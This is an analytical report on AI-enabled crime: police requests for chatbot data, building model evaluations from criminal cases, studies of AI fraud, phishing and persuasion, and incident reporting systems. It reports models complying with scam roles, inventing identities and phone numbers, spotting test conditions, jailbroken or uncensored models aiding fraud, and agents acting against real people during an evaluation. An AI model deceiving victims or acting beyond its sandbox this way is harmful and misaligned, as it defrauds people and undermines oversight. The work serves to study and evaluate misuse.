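Police can also obtain information from AI companies through legal process. OpenAI discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. It divides requests into three types: non-content requests, for information such as a user's name and account details; content requests, for the conversations themselves; and emergency requests, which are based on the danger to life.

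| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Total requests rose from 309 to 794 in six months, so police are evidently learning that chatbot records exist. That is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI disclosed the content of only 84 accounts in the second half of 2025. Many of those users may not have committed an AI-enabled crime, since detectives can use a chat history, like a search history, to learn what a suspect was thinking about.

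An early warrant shows how narrow the police's interest can be. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. An undercover agent was investigating the administrator of a child abuse site, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts. Investigators asked OpenAI who had typed them. They wanted to identify a suspect, so they would have had no reason to care how well the model answered.

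Emergency requests from the police are the closest equivalent to a company's referrals to them, because both concern danger to life. OpenAI received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026 and made more than 200 referrals in the following three months. It therefore contacts the police about violence far more often than they contact it, which makes sense because officers cannot ask about conversations they don't know exist.

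### What the police send back

Police forces rarely have an established way to tell a provider what a case showed about its model. The new arrangements mostly improve the flow of information from providers to the police. OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact so that it could get information to the authorities quickly. Its *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for better reporting to NCMEC and the police, and its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) offers support to investigators. These measures are sensible, but none ensures that a detective who finds a dangerous answer on a suspect's phone will tell the company that made the model.

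AI companies sometimes learn by accident that a criminal used their product. The Las Vegas police announced at a press conference that the Cybertruck bomber had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account because the attacker's name was in the news. Investigators could inform companies sooner by private message, including about cases that never make the news. Other companies already send such leads. WhatsApp, for example, alerted OpenAI to a scam operation in Cambodia.

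The lack of feedback makes it hard to set the threshold for referrals. Unless the police report back, OpenAI may not know which of the users it referred had bought a weapon and which were writing fiction. It also won't hear about most of the users it decided not to refer, unless one of them commits a crime serious enough to make the news. A company in that position will tend to adjust its rules after each disaster and learn much less from mistaken referrals.

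Evaluators can't tell how much a model helped a user unless they have both the provider's record of what the model wrote and the police's evidence of whether the user followed the advice and whether it worked. Privacy law and the secrecy of investigations are good reasons to limit what providers and the police share, but a detective could confirm that a piece of advice had worked without naming the suspect.

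### Dangerous people and dangerous capabilities

A referral about a dangerous person needs to establish who the user is, where they are and why the threat seems real. A report about a dangerous capability doesn't need the user's name, but it does need the model and version, the full exchange, any safeguards that failed and some evidence that the answer was correct and useful. Either document could therefore be complete for its own purpose and useless for the other.

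The two Tumbler Ridge accounts show the difference. Referring the first account to the police in June 2025 might have saved lives, but the known facts about it, that the user discussed gun violence and was banned, reveal no new AI capability. The second account is much more useful to an evaluator because it suggests that ChatGPT would help a banned user avoid detection, a specific weakness that testers could look for in other models. OpenAI gave the second account to the police soon after the shooting, but the public learned of the weakness from a journalist about seven months later.

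Companies' own reports on misuse contain more information than referral counts do about how a model was used. OpenAI, for example, describes an investment scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously foreign, though OpenAI's account doesn't measure how many more victims replied. The model's role was more central to Anthropic's warning to the authorities about the 2025 espionage campaign, a case that mattered mainly because of the evidence that Claude had done most of the work.

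Most of the 200 referrals probably contain little that is new to an evaluator, because people who threaten others usually reveal their own intentions, and many may never have asked the model for anything difficult. A few referrals may include cases where the model failed to refuse or gave real help. OpenAI could find those cases in its own logs, but a government institute or a rival company could not, and a police force that receives only the user's half of the conversation could not pass on the model's answers.

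## How can criminal cases be turned into tests of AI models?

A police file describes one offence committed with the AI system the offender had at the time, but evaluators need a test they can repeat on each new model. Turning a case into such a test takes people who know how crimes unfold and people who know how to test models. Britain appears to have gone furthest in bringing these two groups together.

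### Britain's criminal misuse team

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* names fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes of concern. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in a written statement that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This breadth matters because a fraudster can download an open-weight model from any country.

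The UK AI Security Institute divides the work into three strands. In risk modelling, staff work out which crimes AI could change and at which stages it would help offenders most. Technical research covers evaluations, analysis of anonymised records of AI use, and planned tests of consumer apps built on AI models. The third strand is interventions. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* reported in July 2025 that the institute had not yet decided what these would be.

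Some tests require a change in the law. Making an image of child sexual abuse is a crime in Britain whatever the purpose, so developers could not check directly whether their models would produce one. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* sets out powers for ministers to authorise developers and charities to run these tests. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published in December 2025 with a safety protocol for developers, warns that testing before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders run themselves.

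In February 2026, AISI published its main study of fraud and began a three-year partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs. The research questions in AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* include how well people can tell an AI from a human in a live conversation. AISI's list of publications to late October 2026 includes many later evaluations of hacking but none of fraud. The list may understate the team's work, because AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods.

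### Links in the United States, Europe and Singapore

The American equivalent, TRAINS, began with national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024 as a group of federal agencies that test AI models together. Its named subjects include nuclear, biological and cyber risks but not fraud, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department is listed as a founding member. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, so either may have joined since.

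Europol has worked on a research "sandbox", a protected computer environment where police can use personal data to develop and check AI tools. Because these tools are built for police work, checking them doesn't show what a commercial chatbot would do for a criminal. A similar environment might suit evaluators who need to study case files, if the law allowed it.

Singapore's AI safety institute led the fraud strand of an international exercise that also involved Britain and the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers gave two AI agents tasks and simulated tools. Of the 79 fraud tasks it lists, 69 came from public test collections and Kenya's team wrote the other ten. The agents behaved safely in only about 35% of the fraud tasks, but they sometimes noticed that the situation was artificial. One agent made up an identity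 for a social security application while advising the user to treat "such simulations" responsibly. This doesn't show whether it would have refused a real request. Tasks built from real criminal cases might have been harder to recognise as a test.

### From a closed case to a test

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A court has convicted a man who emailed bookkeepers at small companies, posed as their managing director and asked for urgent payments.

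Police first remove personal data, including names, account numbers and any wording that could identify a victim. They keep the order of events, the time each step took, and the AI model and version if they know it. They also keep the failed attempts, which an evaluator needs to estimate a success rate. Even with personal data removed, the law may still limit what police can share.

The evaluator then breaks the offence into stages and counts how many targets the offender still had at each one. The man sent 200 emails and got 60 replies. Most of the bookkeepers who replied asked something to check who he was, and only six carried on after hearing his answer. Two paid. The number of payments is therefore:

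200 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.33 = 2

The next step is to find the stage that limited him. Doubling any of the three shares would double the payments, but some shares have more room to grow than others. Before reaching 100%, the share who accept his answer could rise tenfold, while the share who reply could rise only about 3.3 times and the share who pay at the end only threefold. A better tool therefore has the most room to help at the stage where people accept his answer. His working hours may also have limited him, and the file should show how long he spent on each reply.

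Researchers can test that stage harmlessly by having volunteers play bookkeepers at a fictional firm, with play money, and handle a mix of genuine and fake requests. The score is the share of fake requests they approve after asking a checking question. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) used a similar approach to study scam warnings. Its volunteers watched a simulated phone scam in five stages, based on a structured scam script.

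If the test involves AI agents, the evaluator must also isolate it from the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations.

The evaluator runs the test on several models and on people without AI. Suppose that each group has 100 conversations:

| Who answers the bookkeeper (invented scores) | Fake payments approved out of 100 | Compared with people without AI |
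|---|---|---|
| People with a search engine but no AI | 12 | 1 |
| People with a hosted model that refuses some requests | 15 | 1.25 times |
| People with an open-weight model altered to stop refusing | 24 | 2 times |
| The altered model alone | 18 | 1.5 times |

The altered model gives people 12 extra approvals per 100, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 either way, so it probably helps. The hosted model's three extra approvals could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need thousands of conversations to detect an effect that small.

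The last step is to put the result back into the case. If the ratios carry over from volunteers to real bookkeepers, the man would have got four payments from his 200 emails with the altered model's help. The model alone is less persuasive, but suppose it could handle ten times as many emails:

2,000 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.33 = 30

Most of the increase from two payments to 30 comes from volume. An evaluator who looked only at the approval scores would rank the model working alone below the person using the same model, even though the model working alone is more dangerous.

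### AISI's fraud study

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to this method. The researchers built tests of romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They based these on incident reports and Britain's fraud law rather than individual case files, and police and policy experts checked the stages, prompts and scoring.

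The study divided a fraud into planning, gathering information, falsification, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. Each test gave a model two fixed prompts for each stage. In one version the user admitted a criminal purpose, and in the other the user gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a security presentation. An AI grader scored 14 models' answers from 1 to 6 for usability. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2 and ready-to-use material 4.

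Across 20,088 combinations of model, prompt and setting, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Giving an innocent reason raised the average usability score by 0.86 points. The offender's supposed technical skill made little difference.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, concludes that text models give fraudsters limited practical help and attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The second claim seems inconsistent with the paper's results. The two models that someone had deliberately "uncensored" scored 4 or more in 22.5% of their answers, but they supplied only about 6% of all answers, so they account for roughly a quarter of the most useful ones. The rest came from models that nobody had uncensored.

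The study also has no comparison group of people working without AI. Experts judged whether an answer was better than a web search, but nobody attempted the tasks with only a search engine, which Mai and colleagues acknowledge. The scores measure what the models would provide, which is only part of uplift.

### Phishing trials

Trials with human targets come closer to measuring uplift. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of phishing email, which are designed to trick people into clicking a link. Ordinary scam emails from online databases got clicks from 12% of recipients. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

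The human experts did as well as the AI, so the gap between 12% and 54% doesn't show that AI writes better than people. The AI's advantage was that it needed no expert to research each target and write the email.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve (11%) clicked a link. The trial did not include human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can work but not that they work better than human-written ones. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

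This trial is weak evidence that the models differ in how often their emails get clicks. Eight of the 12 clicks came from 91 emails written by Meta's model, while 33 emails from OpenAI's model got none. But if every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, a batch of 33 would get none about one time in five.

### Scams run by language models

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams that begin with friendship or romance and end in a fake investment. In their trial, 22 people chatted by text for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

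The difference is large, but the trial was very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas workers in scam centres have months of practice. The result is decent evidence that an AI can build trust better than a beginner, but weak evidence about how it compares with an experienced scammer.

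*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether current models would carry out a scam themselves. Ten models played a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Their instructions never used the word "scam". The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), and running both sides of the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment. xAI's Grok refused every time, but eight of the ten complied in almost every conversation.

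The buyers were also AI models, so the 61% isn't a reliable estimate of how many people would pay. Buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity, much like the bookkeepers in the invented case, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model agreed to sell. Moonshot's Kimi model gave these buyers an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. But buyers in Squire's set-up couldn't make calls, and a real buyer might have rung the number.

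### Persuasion and manipulation

Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment on the underlying ability to influence people, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. Others read cards with similarly one-sided information. Participants then chose whether to act on their views, including by committing money.

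The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects varied between subjects and countries, so a test built from a Hong Kong case may not predict well what would work in Britain. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful, so evaluators who count manipulative sentences in a transcript also need to find out what the listener did.

Earlier experiments summarised by Akbulut and colleagues had mixed results on whether tailoring messages to the listener helps. One found that tailored messages were significantly more persuasive. Another found only small effects from tailoring and much larger ones from filling the answers with facts. Scammers' factual claims are mostly false, so it is unclear how far the second result applies to fraud.

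### Do the results match what police see?

The experiments and the police evidence match most closely on what AI is useful for. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. OpenAI found the same routine uses when it investigated scam networks.

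The insiders knew of no scam that AI ran from start to finish, and senior staff always handled the final push for money. Cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than a model. Squire's figure of 2.5 cents suggests that cost may no longer prevent a short scam. But the typical payment in that test came by the third turn, while a romance scam can take months.

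Europol's claim that fraud centres use voice chatbots to screen victims is plausible given laboratory work. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes a system called ViKing that extracted sensitive information over the phone in controlled experiments. It also notes that such studies have mostly measured success and cost, without examining how people judge the voices.

Crime statistics are much less useful for checking the experiments. In the AISI study, models gave the most help with impersonating chief executives and less with romance scams. The FBI's 2025 figures for losses tagged as AI-related follow the same order. According to iTnews, they were more than $30 million for business email compromise and more than $19 million for romance and confidence scams. But romance and confidence scams accounted for more of the tagged complaints. Police also can't confirm a click rate, because people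 rarely report the emails they ignore.

### Old cases and new models

Case-based tests can be out of date, because offenders may have moved on to other models and methods by the time a case closes. The AISI study shows how a test can miss a new method. Its prompts mostly asked for advice and materials, as a fraudster using a chatbot in 2025 might have done. Squire told the model to run the conversation itself, which is closer to the automated fraud that police now worry about. The two studies set different tasks, so the newer models' willingness in Squire's test doesn't contradict AISI's low scores.

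A refusal can also mislead evaluators, because it shows only that a model won't do something in its present form, and an offender can alter an open-weight model until it complies. AISI included two altered models, but one was a version of Llama 3.1 with only eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model altered in the same way might help a fraudster much more. Evaluators should remove the refusals from the strongest open-weight models before testing what they can do, and report separate scores for ability and willingness.

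Counting refusals can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused to play Squire's seller, but in 88 of its 113 conversations it stayed in the role and agreed that the buyer did not have to pay anything until delivery, so the buyer's money was safe.

Simulated victims are another weakness. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also used AI models on both sides, acknowledges that such simulations can't fully capture real people's emotions and knowledge. Real people may also do something outside the conversation, such as phoning a relative.

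Yet *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* also gives a good reason to keep using old cases. Many scammers still build trust first, then increase the pressure and ask for money late, even when AI supplies the words or the voice. Even after its software is obsolete, a case from 2023 can therefore remain a useful guide to how the conversation unfolds. Evaluators can keep the case's structure and replace the model, while specialists playing criminals look for methods not found in any case.

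Real cases also help evaluators choose what to test. In one scam operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on the early stages of finding victims and gaining their trust. Automating those stages would remove most of the labour, even if a person still had to ask for the money. Someone designing a romance scam test without such evidence might concentrate on the demand for money, since that is when the victim loses it.

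## How can police records feed AI incident databases?

Evaluators can search AI incident databases for real cases, but almost all their information comes from the press. Journalists often get their facts about a crime from the police, so details may pass through a press conference, an article and a database editor before an evaluator reads them. Police records sent directly to the databases could keep more of what the investigators knew.

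### Where the databases get their cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on people to send in reports, mostly news articles. Human editors check each submission and group those about the same event under one number. An entry requires only "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, and most of those who corresponded with the database were passing on stories they happened to read.

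The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models pick out those in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It is larger than AIID partly because software reads far more news than AIID's contributors do. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

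The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify AIID's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The tracker collects no cases of its own, so an incident that appears in both AIID and the MIT tracker has only one source.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 9,705 entries from AIID, the OECD's monitor and a third collection called AIAAIC. Every entry was based on a news article.

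### How many entries concern fraud

Fraud is one of the largest categories of recorded AI incidents. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* listed 426 incidents caused by malicious actors and classified 329 of them as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews reviewed the AI Incident Database's 346 incidents for 2025 and found that 132 of them (38%) involved fraud.

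Scams, impersonation and fraud made up only 18% of a later batch, or 27 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The drop doesn't mean that AI-enabled fraud halved, because Atherton, who edits the database, gave each incident a single category and spent part of the period searching for older cases from Kosovo. Those cases account for at least 15 of the new entries, and nearly all of them are political. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

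The dates are also an unreliable guide to when AI-enabled crimes began. At least 11 of the 27 scams happened before 2026. One of them, in which a British father lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake advertisement, is dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder. Another entry describes an "AI-themed" investment scam network. As with the FBI's tag, it is unclear whether the criminals used AI or only advertised it.

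### What the press misses

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the case and tell somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. A case must pass every filter, so modest losses at each one add up to a large loss overall.

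The databases are also more likely to miss some incidents than others. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk has a good chance of being recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found the same bias toward sudden, legally visible events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the databases over-represent large AI companies from English-speaking countries. If a gang clones voices with an obscure program, the incident is unlikely to be listed under that program's name.

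No one has measured what share of AI-enabled crime the databases cover. Mengesha and colleagues came closest by looking for AI-enabled cyberattacks that led to data breaches at large financial organisations. AIID had one matching incident in the year to October 2024 and two in the following year, while the OECD's monitor had three and four. The telecoms company Verizon published a collection of investigated breaches that included 117 and 50 at such organisations in the same two years. But Verizon did not record which of them involved AI, so the comparison gives no coverage rate. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not show whether the danger from these attacks was rising or falling, or whether the danger from deepfake scams was.

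Police records would avoid the filters that depend on publicity. A detective could report a case that no journalist had heard of, and in more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into types but not to work out their causes. Police records would help much less with the first two filters, because officers also miss crimes that victims don't report and AI use that victims don't notice.

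### A minimum record

A useful record needs to include the offence, the stage at which the offender used AI, the tool and version, the harm, the dates and the legal status. It also needs separate confidence ratings for whether the offender used AI and for which tool, because investigators may be certain that a voice was synthetic without knowing what produced it.

Three levels of confidence would probably be enough. "Suspected" would mean that only the victim's impression or the circumstances point to AI. "Probable" would require independent pieces of evidence that agree, and "established" would require a device, a provider's log or a confession backed by documents. On this scale, the use of AI in the Huangshi calls is probable, because three women separately recognised their grandsons' voices, but the tool is unknown. In the fake Biden call, the use of AI is established, but the use of Eleven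 Labs' software is only probable, since it rests on an audio analysis and the magician's account. Most complaints with the FBI's tag would rate no higher than suspected.

The record below describes an invented case, in which a man telephoned the parents of students living abroad and pretended to be their children.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and version | 0417, version 2 |
| Offence | Fraud |
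| Stage | Engaging the victim: cloned voice on the telephone. The offender chose the victims and collected the money himself |
| Was AI used? | Established: voice samples, cloned audio and software on a seized laptop |
| Tool and version | Open-weight voice model, version 2.1, with the digital fingerprint of the file. Probable: no log links it to every call |
| Safeguards | None found on the laptop |
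| Harm | £61,000 lost by nine families |
| Failed attempts | 43 other calls, reasons mostly unknown |
| First known use | 3 March 2026 |
| Discovered by police | 19 May 2026 |
| Entered in the database | 2 June 2026 |
| Legal status | One man charged, trial pending |
| Linked records | Nine complaints, two news articles, one AIID incident |

The three dates separate the delay in discovery from the delay in data entry. Police took 77 days to discover the first use and another 14 to enter it in the database, so faster data entry could shorten the lag by two weeks at most. If the database recorded only the date of entry, an evaluator might think the gang had started using the model in June.

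The stage takes its name from the AI Security Institute's fraud tests, so that a tester could find every case in which AI helped engage a victim.

The field for safeguards is based on *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), which describes a system that matches past incidents to new AI products. After 21 people tried the system, the researchers added 13 features to their incident records, including existing safeguards and legal jurisdiction. A short police form that officers complete would be better than one that includes all 13 features but is left mostly blank. Detectives gain nothing from filling in the form, and Amazon's reports of child abuse material show that people who must file a report may still leave out useful details if those details are optional.

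### Counting a case once

Duplicates are already a serious problem. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles on the topic, they had three individual cases.

Much of the duplication occurs because the monitor's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate events. Criminal cases are especially prone to duplication because they make news at the arrest, charge, trial and sentence, often months apart.

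Police records could make double counting worse. The invented fraud produced nine complaints, an investigation and two news articles, which a careless database editor could count as 12 incidents. The simplest remedy is to keep one numbered record for each criminal scheme, count the victims within it, and link all related complaints, investigations and articles to that number. Linking also matters when two police forces investigate the same gang, or when the police and an AI provider each report part of the same case.

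Good matching has another benefit, because the overlap between two lists can help to estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count patients. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of cases on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the police list 200 AI-enabled frauds in a year, a news-based database lists 50, and ten appear on both lists. The database then includes 5% of the police cases. If its 50 entries are also 5% of all such frauds, the total is 1,000.

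The estimate depends on editors matching cases correctly across the two lists. If they recognised only five of the ten shared cases, the estimate would rise to 2,000. The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. But many news stories come from police announcements, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, and better matching can't correct this. A rough figure with a known bias would still be better than none.

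### When the facts or the verdict change

A verdict should change the legal status in a record without automatically changing the record's description of the AI involved. Steve Kramer's record, for example, would need separate entries for his acquittal, his fine, the civil judgment and his established use of a cloned voice.

Suppose the jury in the invented case acquits because someone else had been using the laptop. The legal status changes, but the evidence about the voice model does not. If an expert shows at trial that a human mimic made the calls, the record should rate the use of AI as "ruled out" and give the date and reason. The record should not be deleted, because other databases may have copied the earlier version, and their editors would have nothing to check their copies against.

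Existing databases differ in how well they update entries as a case develops. AIID's editors revise old entries, and Atherton mentions that some titles may change on review. In the OECD monitor, a language model summarizes each event when the software adds it, so an acquittal a year later would probably appear as a new event and the original accusation would stay unchanged. The OECD plans to add court rulings, which would help if the software links each ruling to the right incident.

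Police forces would also have to send the corrections. A detective has little reason to reopen a form after a trial, so the database's operators should ask for an update at fixed intervals until the case is closed. Until then, readers should treat the suspect's guilt as undecided.

### Britain's proposed database of misused tools

Britain has come closest to such a system, though only with a proposal. In *AI and Serious Online Crime*, published in March 2025 by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), Burton and colleagues recommended an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency. Police would systematically log the AI tools that criminals misused, and the taskforce would keep the central database, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025). The taskforce would also look for bottlenecks that slow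 criminals' adoption of AI.

Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* lists a recommendation that police intelligence should "systematically inform" AI evaluations, to make models less willing to comply with criminal requests. A log of the AI tools used in crimes would help evaluators choose which models to test, but to build a test from it, they would also need to know the stage of the crime and the outcome.

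The National Crime Agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations (Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*). When asked in October 2025 about progress on AI-enabled crime, a justice minister said that a group of senior officials from the police, prosecution service and courts was considering the risks to the criminal justice system (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

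In June 2026 the government instead launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to help police forces in England and Wales use AI. The centre includes a PoliceAI Threat Hub, which coordinates the police response to criminal misuse of AI, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The College of Policing hosts the centre, not the National Crime Agency.

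The hub has taken on part of the taskforce's job. Its announced work includes deepfake image abuse, detection tools and training, but not a database of misused tools. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* promises a public register of the AI tools police officers use, with a first version due in autumn 2026.

Fraud data may go to a separate Online Crime Centre, which the National Crime Agency, the Home Office and the City of London Police have been piloting. The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025/2026* describes the centre as a step-change in data sharing. Both the centre and the Threat Hub could record which AI tools fraudsters use, so a detective would need to know which of them to tell. The hub would make more sense, since AI-enabled crime includes offences other than fraud and the hub already works for all 43 forces in England and Wales.

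### What AI laws require companies to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report them, usually to regulators. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must report to the EU's AI Office. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) puts the deadlines for reporting serious incidents at two to 15 days.

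The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce it a year later. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. Mengesha and colleagues point out that both laws cover only a handful of developers and a narrow range of events, such as catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model.

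| Law | Who reports | To whom | Would the invented voice-clone fraud count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | National authorities | Almost certainly not: a general voice-cloning tool is not a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Providers | EU AI Office | Almost certainly not: the model is too small |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | No: the harm is far too small |
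| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | State government | No, for the same reason |

Police have a small role under AI incident reporting laws. Under California's SB 53, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority can be a police force. In Europe, a police force that uses a high-risk AI system can be a deployer with a duty to report failures. Those reports would be useful for cases such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, several of which are already in the AI Incident Database (AIID). None of the laws requires police to report how a criminal used AI.

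The public will also see little of what companies report. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, but the reporting threshold is so high that these may contain very few incidents. If lawmakers want early warning of AI-enabled fraud, they will have to create a separate reporting duty or pay the police to supply records voluntarily.

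### The European drug warning system

Police already provide early warning of new drugs. In the European Union's system, which dates from 1997, officers seize an unfamiliar powder or pill, a forensic laboratory identifies the chemical, and a national office reports it to the EU's drugs agency. Hospitals and poison centres add reports of illness. The agency can then warn every member state about a substance that only one of them has found.

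By the end of 2024 the agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new substances. Of these, 47 had appeared in Europe for the first time that year, down from a peak of 101 in 2014. At the 2024 rate, a similar monitoring system for AI would need to examine about one new tool a week, which seems feasible for a small team.

The drug system was slow in one of its best-known cases. Countries first reported mephedrone, a stimulant sold openly in shops as a "legal high", in 2008, but the EU did not require its members to ban it until December 2010. The agency had detected the drug early, and most of the delay came afterwards. Since 2018, a law has given the agency five weeks to write an initial report on a worrying substance and six weeks to complete a full risk assessment once the Commission requests it.

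Detection can fail too. Standard blood tests miss some new opioids, so a laboratory may identify one as the cause of a death only if someone thinks to test for it. When governments ban one chemical, producers often switch to a slightly different one.

The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest at the laboratory stage. A seized powder stays the same, and a chemist in another country can confirm what it is. A cloned voice on a victim's phone is only the software's output, and examining it may not reveal which program made it. If the program runs on a company's servers, the company may have changed it by the time anyone investigates. A seized drug may also be new to science, whereas the AI models found in criminal cases have so far mostly been available to everyone.

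An open-weight model on a seized laptop is much more like a drug sample. Police can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, which will match every exact copy, and a laboratory can run the model to see what it does. Even a slight alteration changes the fingerprint, as a small chemical change makes a new drug, but an expert can still compare the altered model with known ones. A European system for AI could start with these files because they are the only kind of evidence that police forces could examine, compare and share roughly as they do drugs.

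### Bank reports and the deepfake search term

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In November 2024, FinCEN warned them about fraudsters who used deepfakes, especially altered identity documents, to get past identity checks. It asked banks to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any report related to the alert, so that analysts could find all those reports with one search.

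FinCEN's alert is a clever way to turn an existing system into a detector without a new law or database, and FinCEN could introduce another reporting term if criminals adopted a different tool. The alert also gave banks warning signs, such as a customer's photograph that appears altered or does not fit the stated date of birth. Bank staff should therefore make fewer mistakes in identifying AI use than victims who mention AI in a complaint to the FBI. Banks must also keep the supporting documents for five years, so a suspicious image may still exist when an investigator asks for it.

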